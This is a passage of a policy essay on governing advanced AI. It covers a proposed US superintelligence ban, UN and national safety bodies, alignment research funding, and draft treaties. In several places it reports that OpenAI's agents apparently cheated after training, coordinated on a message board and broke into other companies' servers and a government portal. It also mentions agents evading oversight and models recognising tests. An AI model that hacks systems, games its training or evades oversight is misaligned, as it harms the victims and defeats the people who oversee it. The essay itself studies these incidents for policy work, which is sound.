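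The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would generally apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the department could adjust every year. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Such a rule needs an exception for safety repairs, because otherwise a company could not retrain a public model to remove a dangerous tendency it had found.

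People who recklessly broke certain provisions could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

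Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence during September. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By the time they introduced the bill, the definition covered systems that *exceed* human abilities across *most* domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also covered systems capable of disempowering humanity.

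The earlier wording might have banned systems that already exist, since today's models match people at many tasks. The later wording is narrower but still hard to apply. If officials listed 100 domains and set the threshold at 50, a developer could comply by keeping its model weak in a few unimportant ones. No one can safely test directly whether a system could disempower humanity, so officials would have to infer this from separate abilities, such as hacking, deception and self-replication.

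A ban on *developing* superintelligence is even harder to apply, because nobody can measure a model's abilities before its training starts. The sponsors compare their penalties to those for unlawfully building nuclear weapons. But AI researchers can't specify in advance what would produce superintelligence, as physicists can for a bomb. A prosecutor would struggle to show that a developer recklessly ignored a risk that experts disagreed about.

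The pause avoids much of this difficulty because a developer can estimate the amount of computation before training, and officials don't need to predict what the model will do. However, a computation threshold covers harmless models above it and misses dangerous ones below it. A workable ban would probably need similar proxies, with repeated tests during training and a duty to stop when a model exceeds a specified limit.

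OpenAI's leaders have instead suggested capping how far superintelligence may surpass people and raising the cap as safety techniques improve. This is more flexible than a permanent ban, but it would still require measuring how far a system's intelligence exceeds that of people.

The House bill, H.R. 10538, is before the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate bill, S. 5493, is before the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Sanders intends to revive the legislation in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. President Trump told the UN in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", so he would probably veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In the House, that is 290 votes if every member votes, about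 30 more than the Democrats' 259 seats.

### Slow down, pause or prohibit?

Some people inside AI companies support the prohibition. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, says the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes both. Their work gives them relevant knowledge, but employees who chose to endorse a ban don't represent their colleagues.

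Amodei considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Besides worrying about authoritarian states, he believes companies can build AI safely and that it will bring great benefits. Those benefits are a good reason to limit how long a pause lasts. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill has no fixed end, so a government that disliked AI could prolong it by leaving the new department understaffed, while one that disliked the pause could shorten it by quickly filling the posts and writing weak rules.

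The objection about foreign rivals also applies to Amodei's own proposal. He says American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the invented example, a 90-day wait delays the fifth generation by 12 months, which could use up that lead if Chinese companies improved their models without waiting. Sanders and Casar would add international agreements to the export controls that Amodei favours.

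Sanders also argues that uncertainty is a reason to act, and that Congress should take experts' fears seriously before a catastrophe happens, even though they may be misplaced. This argument supports a temporary pause better than a permanent ban, since Congress can end a pause if the evidence becomes reassuring. A ban could also allow for new evidence if it included a way to approve a system that independent scientists judged controllable.

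Sen. Bernie Sanders's office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to halt or pause if their technology outran their safeguards. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. These promises are weak while each company alone decides whether its condition has been met. To make them enforceable, a law would have to specify what evidence triggers a stop and give the decision to people who understand the models but don't profit from them.

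## International scientific panels, safety institutes and research funds

To apply a law on when companies must stop, a government needs people who understand frontier models but don't profit from them. Few governments employ enough of them. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Several international bodies try to pool this expertise. They can't give companies orders, so they can lower the risk of losing control only by changing what developers, lawmakers and researchers know.

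*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that international bodies could perform. Four concern science and technology: building consensus on risks, doing or funding safety research, developing frontier AI, and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The scientific and technical functions mostly need money, staff and trust, while monitoring and control need the consent of powerful states.

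Since 2023, governments have set up bodies to assess the evidence and test models. They also fund alignment research together, though nobody has built the joint laboratory that Ho and colleagues describe.

### Who writes the assessments

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

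The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the American delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Panel nevertheless includes two Americans, along with two Chinese scientists.

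The Panel must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and it can add short briefs on particular topics. It may report that developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, but it may not recommend that governments require independent tests. Governments can still easily infer advice from the preliminary report. It compares AI with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders do assess, and calls a UN platform for talks between developers and states "one promising option".

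The Panel is not allowed to study military AI. This is a serious gap, because an AI agent in a weapons system could be among the most dangerous to lose control of. However, some states would probably have refused to create the Panel without this restriction.

The members wrote the preliminary report in about three months, and the United Nations (2026) released it on 1 July. Three of its findings directly concern control. Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems don't yet exist. Nobody has turned "human oversight" into a requirement that an inspector can measure. Tests of one agent at a time can't detect the risks that emerge when many agents interact. Eight days after the release, OpenAI's agents, which had coordinated on a message board, broke into the first of two other companies.

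The countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides its secretariat. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, and more than 100 experts contributed. Ho and colleagues looked instead to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model, which gives governments much more say over the text of its reports.

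| | UN Panel | *International AI Safety Report* | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes** | 40 members whom the General Assembly appoints | Independent experts under a chair, Yoshua Bengio | Scientists whom the IPCC selects, mostly from government nominations |
| **What governments can do to the text** | Nothing; the UN doesn't review or approve it | Advise through their nominees; the experts decide | Approve the summary for policymakers line by line |
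| **How authors treat disagreement** | They seek broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point | The experts have full discretion | Authors can reject changes that contradict the underlying science |

Line-by-line approval is slow and tends to produce cautious wording, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily disown it later. Neither AI report has that advantage. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, while governments need assessments that take account of politics. He adds that a body loses its authority when it stops balancing these needs.

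Governments also influence the Panel in ways other than editing. They appoint its members, and Germany, Japan and Spain helped pay for the preliminary report, along with the Omidyar Network Fund. In 2027 the General Assembly can decide whether the Panel continues. Britain's delegate asked the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, which would help outsiders tell a scientific compromise from a political one.

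Bengio helps lead both bodies, and the Panel cites the Safety Report, so agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Testing the same model in several countries

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and does or funds safety research. Britain and the United States created the first two in November 2023. A year later, ten members formed an international network that did not include China. The ten were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Its members chose a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in December 2025, and Britain took on the job of coordinating it.

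The members differ widely in funding, staff and legal powers. Australia gave its institute A$29.9 million over four years, Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five, and Japan's institute has employed about 23 people. Only the EU's AI Office can fine a developer. Most of the others test a company's unreleased models only if the company agrees.

The network has run three joint exercises. The first, in late 2024, was a pilot to find out whether institutes in different countries could run the same tests. American, British and Singaporean testers examined the academic knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a text it was given.

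In the second exercise, led by Singapore, the institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Both people and an AI judge graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge varied between languages and types of harm.

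The second finding is more troubling because an unreliable judge can reverse a result. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 8% of prompts in English and 12% in Kiswahili. If the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers in English but only half of those in Kiswahili, the measured rates are 7.2% in English and 6% in Kiswahili, so the model looks safer in Kiswahili even though its safeguards are weaker there. Translation can also add errors, since a literal version of an English threat may not sound threatening in another language.

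The preliminary report shows that models can make serious errors in languages with little training data. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak, has turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. A similar error could weaken control of an agent if it reliably obeys an order to stop in English but misunderstands the same order in Tigrinya. Tests conducted only in English would miss this problem.

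The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents rather than models' answers. Singapore led tests of whether agents leak sensitive information or assist fraud, and Britain led tests of hacking. The institutes focused on how to run such tests rather than ranking the models, because agent testing is so new that a score may depend on choices nobody has standardised.

One such choice is the number of attempts. If an agent has a 20% chance of completing a break-in on each attempt, a laboratory that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%, and one that allows ten independent attempts will report 89%. Both figures are correct, but a law that banned agents with a success rate above 50% would ban this agent only if the developer hired the second laboratory.

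Joint exercises can therefore make legal thresholds more meaningful by showing which details a standard must specify. They have done less to measure the risk of losing control, because none of the three was designed to test whether an agent would resist shutdown or disable a monitor, and the models they used are now old.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants more countries to be able to take part. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, he called for comparable assessments, common terminology and the ability to test AI in local conditions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He said a UN-supported network for building such skills now includes 27 centres in five regions.

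Cooperation also depends on what each government wants its institute to do. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and its mission included protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. In October 2026 the government renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its technical staff can still compare methods with colleagues abroad, but the network can't require its members to pursue a shared purpose.

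### Paying for alignment research

Better tests help people find misalignment but don't remove it. Governments can also fund research into methods that might remove it. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million. Its partners included Canada's safety institute, the charitable funder Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, which brought the total to £27 million, and the institute had announced the first 60 projects, in eight countries.

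If all the money went to those 60 projects, each would receive £450,000 on average. That can pay for a small team of mathematicians or computer scientists, but the whole fund is small compared with the cost of developing one leading model. The Project therefore looks for ideas that don't require training such a model, and has invited proposals from fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science.

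*Debate* shows what those fields could contribute. People can't check everything that a very capable system claims, so researchers propose having two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a human judge. They hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth. But a dishonest debater can split a false argument into so many steps that its opponent can't find the error, even when it knows there is one. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, who work at the British institute and Google DeepMind, proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system breaks the claim into smaller ones, and the other only has to estimate how likely it is that each smaller claim is true. Under certain mathematical assumptions, the honest side can then win without vastly more computing power than the dishonest one.

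It is still unclear whether those assumptions hold for real models, and the same will be true of much of the theoretical work that governments fund. The Alignment Project made its first grants less than a year ago, so it is too early to judge them by whether developers adopt the results.

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to discuss which AI safety problems deserve funding. They included employees of leading American companies and researchers from Chinese institutions. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sorts the work into three areas: building systems that are trustworthy, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after deployment. These areas are meant to work as layers, with later ones catching the failures of earlier ones. Researchers updated the consensus in 2026.

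Participants can agree on a list of priorities without committing to spend money or share results. The list mainly helps funders in one country see which problems researchers elsewhere also consider unsolved.

### A joint laboratory

Ho and colleagues suggest a more ambitious AI Safety Project, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN and the experimental fusion reactor ITER. It would bring together leading researchers and give them computing power and access to advanced models. Physicists built CERN jointly because few European countries could afford such machines alone. University alignment researchers similarly can't afford to train frontier models.

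However, CERN owns its accelerators, whereas companies own the frontier models that a joint laboratory would study. Ho and colleagues identify two main obstacles to such a laboratory. Developers may fear that it would leak their secrets or let someone steal the weights, and it would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can influence a model before its release. For example, a researcher at OpenAI who had understood the message board in May might have prevented the July break-ins, but a researcher in Geneva would not have known that the board existed.

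The laboratory could reduce both problems by working on models that are about a year behind the frontier. Companies would risk less by lending these models, and could keep their own safety teams. The researchers would learn less about the newest dangers, but a method that fails on last year's agents is unlikely to work on stronger ones.

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a single international laboratory that would develop advanced AI while its member states forbade everyone else to do so. In theory, this would end the race between developers. But it would require the power to give binding orders, which scientific bodies lack, and if the laboratory made a mistake, no rival could show that a safer design was possible.

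### Whether shared knowledge lowers the risk

Better methods can reduce the risk of losing control by making AI systems safer to build. An assessment can also reduce it by changing what developers expect from a race, as in the earlier example with two developers. The assessment helps only if it is accurate and developers believe it while they still have time to act.

Accurate safety assessments depend heavily on companies' cooperation. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledges that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. This data can mislead them even if every number is true, because a developer that runs five versions of a test and shares only the best result will look safer than it is. Outsiders also can't use some promising methods on a closed model, such as a program that checks its internal activity for signs of dishonesty,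 unless the company gives them access.

Independent scientists can partly correct for limited access by reporting which information they were not allowed to see. They can't compel anyone to show them more, but statutes can, so scientific bodies and legal duties complement each other. For example, the outside audits in the FRONTIER Act would produce evidence that an international panel could compare across companies, if the law let the auditors publish it.

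Timing is a problem even with full disclosure. The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments either decide before they have good evidence or wait until it may be too late. It cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks they can complete would be three to eight times as long by the next annual report.

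The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a faster schedule before the Panel existed. Working groups would publish reports, update them after six months, and write special reports on urgent topics. They would release all of these as preliminary drafts. The General Assembly chose an annual report but also lets the Panel publish briefs, which allows some of the same speed. The Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident two months after the companies disclosed it, without waiting for final editing.

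Scientific bodies that report annually would do better to concentrate on findings about methods and causes, which stay useful for longer than descriptions of the latest model. A benchmark score may be out of date within months, but the discovery that models can recognise when they are being tested remains useful to anyone designing new tests.

Even timely evidence may do little to help governments choose policies. The preliminary report counts more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to companies' own codes, and finds that people rarely measure whether these instruments work. The Panel says it can't yet draw confident conclusions about their effectiveness. It can therefore tell a government that AI agents sometimes evade oversight, but it has little evidence about which law would prevent this.

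Alignment research has a different drawback, because it can also make AI systems more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as a way to make models follow people's intentions. It also made chatbots far more useful, which attracted customers and investment. Richard Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many supposed safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability. A fund that rewarded progress on those benchmarks might mostly pay for more capable models.

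Developers can also respond to a safer technique by building something riskier, as in the earlier models of racing. These drawbacks are a reason to prioritise work that adds little to a model's usefulness, such as detecting hidden misbehaviour or shutting down agents that resist. Companies have less commercial reason to pay for that work, so public money is also more likely to add to what they already do.

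### What rivals can afford to share

Governments that see AI as a contest may refuse to share even safety research. The American delegate who opposed the UN Panel spoke of technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, examines when such fears are justified, based on whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give the other side a chance to do harm. It finds that these risks vary a great deal between areas of research.

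They find two areas especially suitable. One is research on verification, which is how one state checks that another keeps an agreement. The other is shared protocols, such as common procedures for managing a model's risks. Both are useful mainly if the other side has them too, and neither requires anyone to hand over a model.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to share. A good test of whether an agent can attack a power grid partly describes how to attack one, and the results would show a rival how capable the agent is. States could still compare how they score answers or report uncertainty, as the network did in its exercises, while keeping the most sensitive tasks secret.

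Rivals have shared safety ideas before. In the early 1960s, the United States developed electronic locks that prevented anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the idea publicly in December 1962, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would do something similar, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. He didn't need to explain how the American locks worked, because the general idea was useful on its own.

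AI developers can often separate the useful idea from the secret in the same way. A Chinese developer can read OpenAI's account of the training run that probably encouraged OpenAI's agents to cheat and learn what to look for in its own training, while gaining almost nothing that would help it build a stronger model. But OpenAI has good reason to share the exact steps by which the agents broke into other companies' servers only with the people who must repair those servers.

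## Agreements between states

Rival governments lose little by telling each other why an AI agent misbehaved. Promising to limit what they build is much riskier, because a government that keeps the promise while its rival cheats may fall behind. The fifth premise of the case for regulation is that enough states will take part soon enough despite this risk. In early December 2026, no treaty in force limited how anyone could train or use a frontier model.

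### Declarations and company promises

The governments that met at Bletchley in 2023, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They agreed to identify risks together and develop their own policies, but they set no limits and appointed nobody to check.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies rather than states made a stronger promise. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks and define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. A company that kept this promise might have to stop work even if no law required it, but each company decides for itself what level of risk is intolerable.

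Governments at the Seoul summit also agreed to work towards common thresholds for severe risks. China attended but didn't sign that statement. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the final declaration while the United States and Britain refused.

### A hotline and an unwritten understanding

After President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, held a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced two further steps: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same in content, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology.

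Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear what would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that each country would quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

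The US-China channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that a break-in by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. According to the same article, OpenAI's agents have already got into an Australian government data portal.

But a government can only report what it knows. If the servers that OpenAI's agents entered in July had belonged to a Chinese company, American officials could not have explained the attack until OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The hotline would therefore work much better if both countries' laws required developers to monitor their agents and report incidents quickly.

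The second step came when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). China's official news agency, quoted by Rediff (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

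Bessent's two phrases also differ. Suppose an AI system identifies 40 trucks as targets in one minute and an officer approves each one as it appears. A human was involved in every decision, but had only a second and a half for each truck. If the rule covers only "major" actions, the strike might not require any human involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

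In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This earlier understanding was narrower but is easier to cite, because the White House put it in writing. Neither understanding affects how companies train or test their models, so neither would have applied to the Hugging Face attack.

### What Washington, Beijing and the UN want

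The American government accepts talks with China but rejects a world regulator. Trump has called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but added that "we have to watch it". Bessent considers America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

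China is more supportive of international institutions. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. China has an interest in such a body because shared rules might weaken the case for American export controls and increase Chinese influence over standards. Supporting an organisation is also much easier for China than letting foreigners decide which AI models Chinese companies may train.

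António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants governments to go beyond voluntary restraint on AI. In September he warned that "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" pauses would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). At the Bridgetown summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He told the Security Council the next day that the framework meant common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and matching safeguards (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

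This framework would be weaker than it sounds. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, says it is a structure within which countries can build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or regulation (HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to work to meet the deadline.

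On 21 September, the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a call to control frontier models. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI systems reach certain capabilities. Guterres welcomed the call and repeated this request, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

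Twenty-two leaders signed the call at first, and by November it had the support of 32 states and the European Commission. The first signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain or France. The call doesn't specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting or what governments could do once they met.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks the call is a distraction. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He would rather the EU and the United States enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. He is probably right that enforcement would work sooner. But governments can do both, and enforcing American law would not restrain a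 Chinese company that operates only in China.

### Three designs for a treaty

Researchers have drafted much more specific agreements. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, from the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, would let companies develop advanced AI until public testers found the risk unacceptable. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe the mechanism:

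1. A network of AI safety institutes sets a compute threshold and revises it as training methods improve.
2. A developer that wants to train a model above the threshold has to accept audits of the model, its security and its management. Public testers examine the model at intervals during development, with some access to its inner workings.
3. The institutes judge whether the risk is acceptable, including the risk of losing control.
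4. If it isn't, the states that have joined the treaty make sure that development pauses.

The treaty would cover military as well as civilian models. Scholefield and colleagues say it would need both the United States and China to be effective. The treaty leaves out gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence to AI systems. The Observatory has suggested that a separate framework convention might cover such risks.

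The third step is the difficult part because tests can't certify that a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two views on how to respond. The researcher Luca Righetti looks for tests that would convince policymakers a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted their own treaty, would make developers prove that a model is safe. For most frontier models there will probably be no proof either way, so the choice between these views would largely determine how many models the treaty stops.

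The Observatory's summary is unclear about who has the burden of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, which puts the burden on the developer, but the duty to pause applies when the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on them. A final text would have to settle this. It would also have to deal with the American institute's conflicting aims, since it has had the task of shielding American technology from foreign rules but would help decide whether American companies must stop.

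A stricter draft accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would therefore prohibit superintelligence and anything that might lead to it. It doesn't wait for a bad test result. Its limits depend on the amount of computation:

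- **Above 10²⁴ operations:** nobody may train a model. The limit for further training of an existing model is 10²³.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴:** the developer's government must report the plan in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency and hand over the training code. The agency has 30 days to respond, can ask for more time, and can pause the training if the model behaves worryingly.
- **Below 10²²:** developers need no permission.

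These limits are low. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times the maximum.

The draft would also require each country to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a declared site that the agency can monitor, within 120 days. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

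The chip limit supports the training limit by making it slow to cheat with a small hidden cluster. At their theoretical top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But if better methods cut the computation needed for a dangerous model to a tenth, the same cluster could train it in about ten weeks. The draft therefore restricts some research into training methods and lets the agency's director lower the thresholds immediately. The director's change lapses after 30 days unless the agency's Executive Council approves it.

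Countries that did not join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Members would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop a non-member from building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this could ultimately mean bombing a data centre. That threat might deter cheating, but acting on a mistaken suspicion could start a war, especially if the suspected country had nuclear weapons.

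The third design is an agency that sets standards and inspects, as the Norwegian and Finnish call envisages. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, describes one version, in which the agency would inspect governments rather than companies. Each state would write the agency's standards into its own law and license its developers, and the agency would check whether the state did this properly. It would certify the states that passed. Certified states would then refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states, or to sell those states specialised chips.

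This approach gives states a commercial reason to join without giving an international body direct power over companies. It works less well against a country with a huge home market and its own chip industry, which China is trying to build. It also excludes military AI.

| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | *If Anyone Builds It* draft | Trager and colleagues' agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | The institutes set it | 10²⁴ operations for new models, with reporting from 10²² | About 10²⁴ operations |
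| **What triggers action** | Institutes find a model's risk unacceptable | Training above the limit, or worrying behaviour below it | A state fails to apply the standards |
| **Membership** | Must include the United States and China | As many states as possible | Any state that meets the standards |
| **Who decides** | A network of national institutes | A new agency with a 15-member council | A new agency, which certifies states |
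| **Sanction** | Member states enforce a pause | A halt to training; loss of chips for outsiders; force as a last resort | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |

Scholefield and colleagues list treaty proposals with thresholds for training computation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The threshold in California's SB 53 is 10²⁶, which is 100,000 times the lowest of these. Nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, so negotiators might find it easier to agree on how to change the threshold than on the threshold itself.

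### Does international law already require regulation?

Druzin and colleagues argue that states don't need a new treaty before they have a duty to act. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI might cause human extinction, although nobody can reliably estimate the probability.
2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible.
3. This principle is part of general international law and covers any threat to humanity's existence.
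4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, including threats from private companies.
5. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. The researchers judged only whether this was plausible, so their answers are little evidence of how likely they thought it was. But the first step of the argument requires only a risk that can't be dismissed.

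The second step raises the question of which risks deserve precaution. Almost any technology could conceivably cause a disaster, and delaying AI could also lead to more deaths if it would have helped cure diseases. The usual reply is that people can recover from a delay but not from extinction. That is a good reason to give extinction extra weight, but it doesn't show how much delay is justified when the probability of extinction is unknown.

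The third step is the weakest. The best-known statement of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, concerns damage to the environment and calls for "cost-effective" measures. In 2011 an international tribunal saw a trend towards precaution becoming part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Other courts have avoided the question, and the United States has long resisted treating precaution as a binding rule. Extending the principle from the environment to AI is a reasonable proposal, but it isn't yet settled law.

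The fourth step has firmer support. The UN committee that interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights says states must protect life against reasonably foreseeable threats, even when private parties cause them. A government that knew a company's agents were attacking hospitals and did nothing would probably breach this duty. Showing that extinction is "reasonably foreseeable" is harder, because experts disagree about whether it could happen.

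The Covenant also has limited legal force in China and the United States. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States has ratified it, but declared that American courts can't apply it without further legislation. Druzin and colleagues could answer that the right to life is also part of customary international law, which would bind both countries.

Even if all five steps hold, the duty is vague. The United States could claim to have regulated by pointing to SB 53 and the White House accord, and China by pointing to its national standard. When Druzin and colleagues wrote, they could say that existing rules dealt with narrower harms than extinction. The EU's code of practice now lists loss of control by name, so states have a stronger reply to that criticism.

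A court could make the duty more precise, but neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Barbados, for example, couldn't sue either country there over weak AI laws unless that country consented. Barbados could instead ask the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion, as Vanuatu and other states did on climate change. In July 2025 the court advised that states have a legal duty to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate. These opinions aren't binding, but they can influence national courts and give smaller countries a stronger position in negotiations.

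### Shared danger between rivals

Rival governments can fear the same accident without trusting each other. If an American company or a Chinese laboratory lost control of an AI that copied itself across the internet, people in both countries would be at risk, as would services such as hospitals. Like the two developers in the invented example, both governments could gain from an agreement that penalised haste equally on each side.

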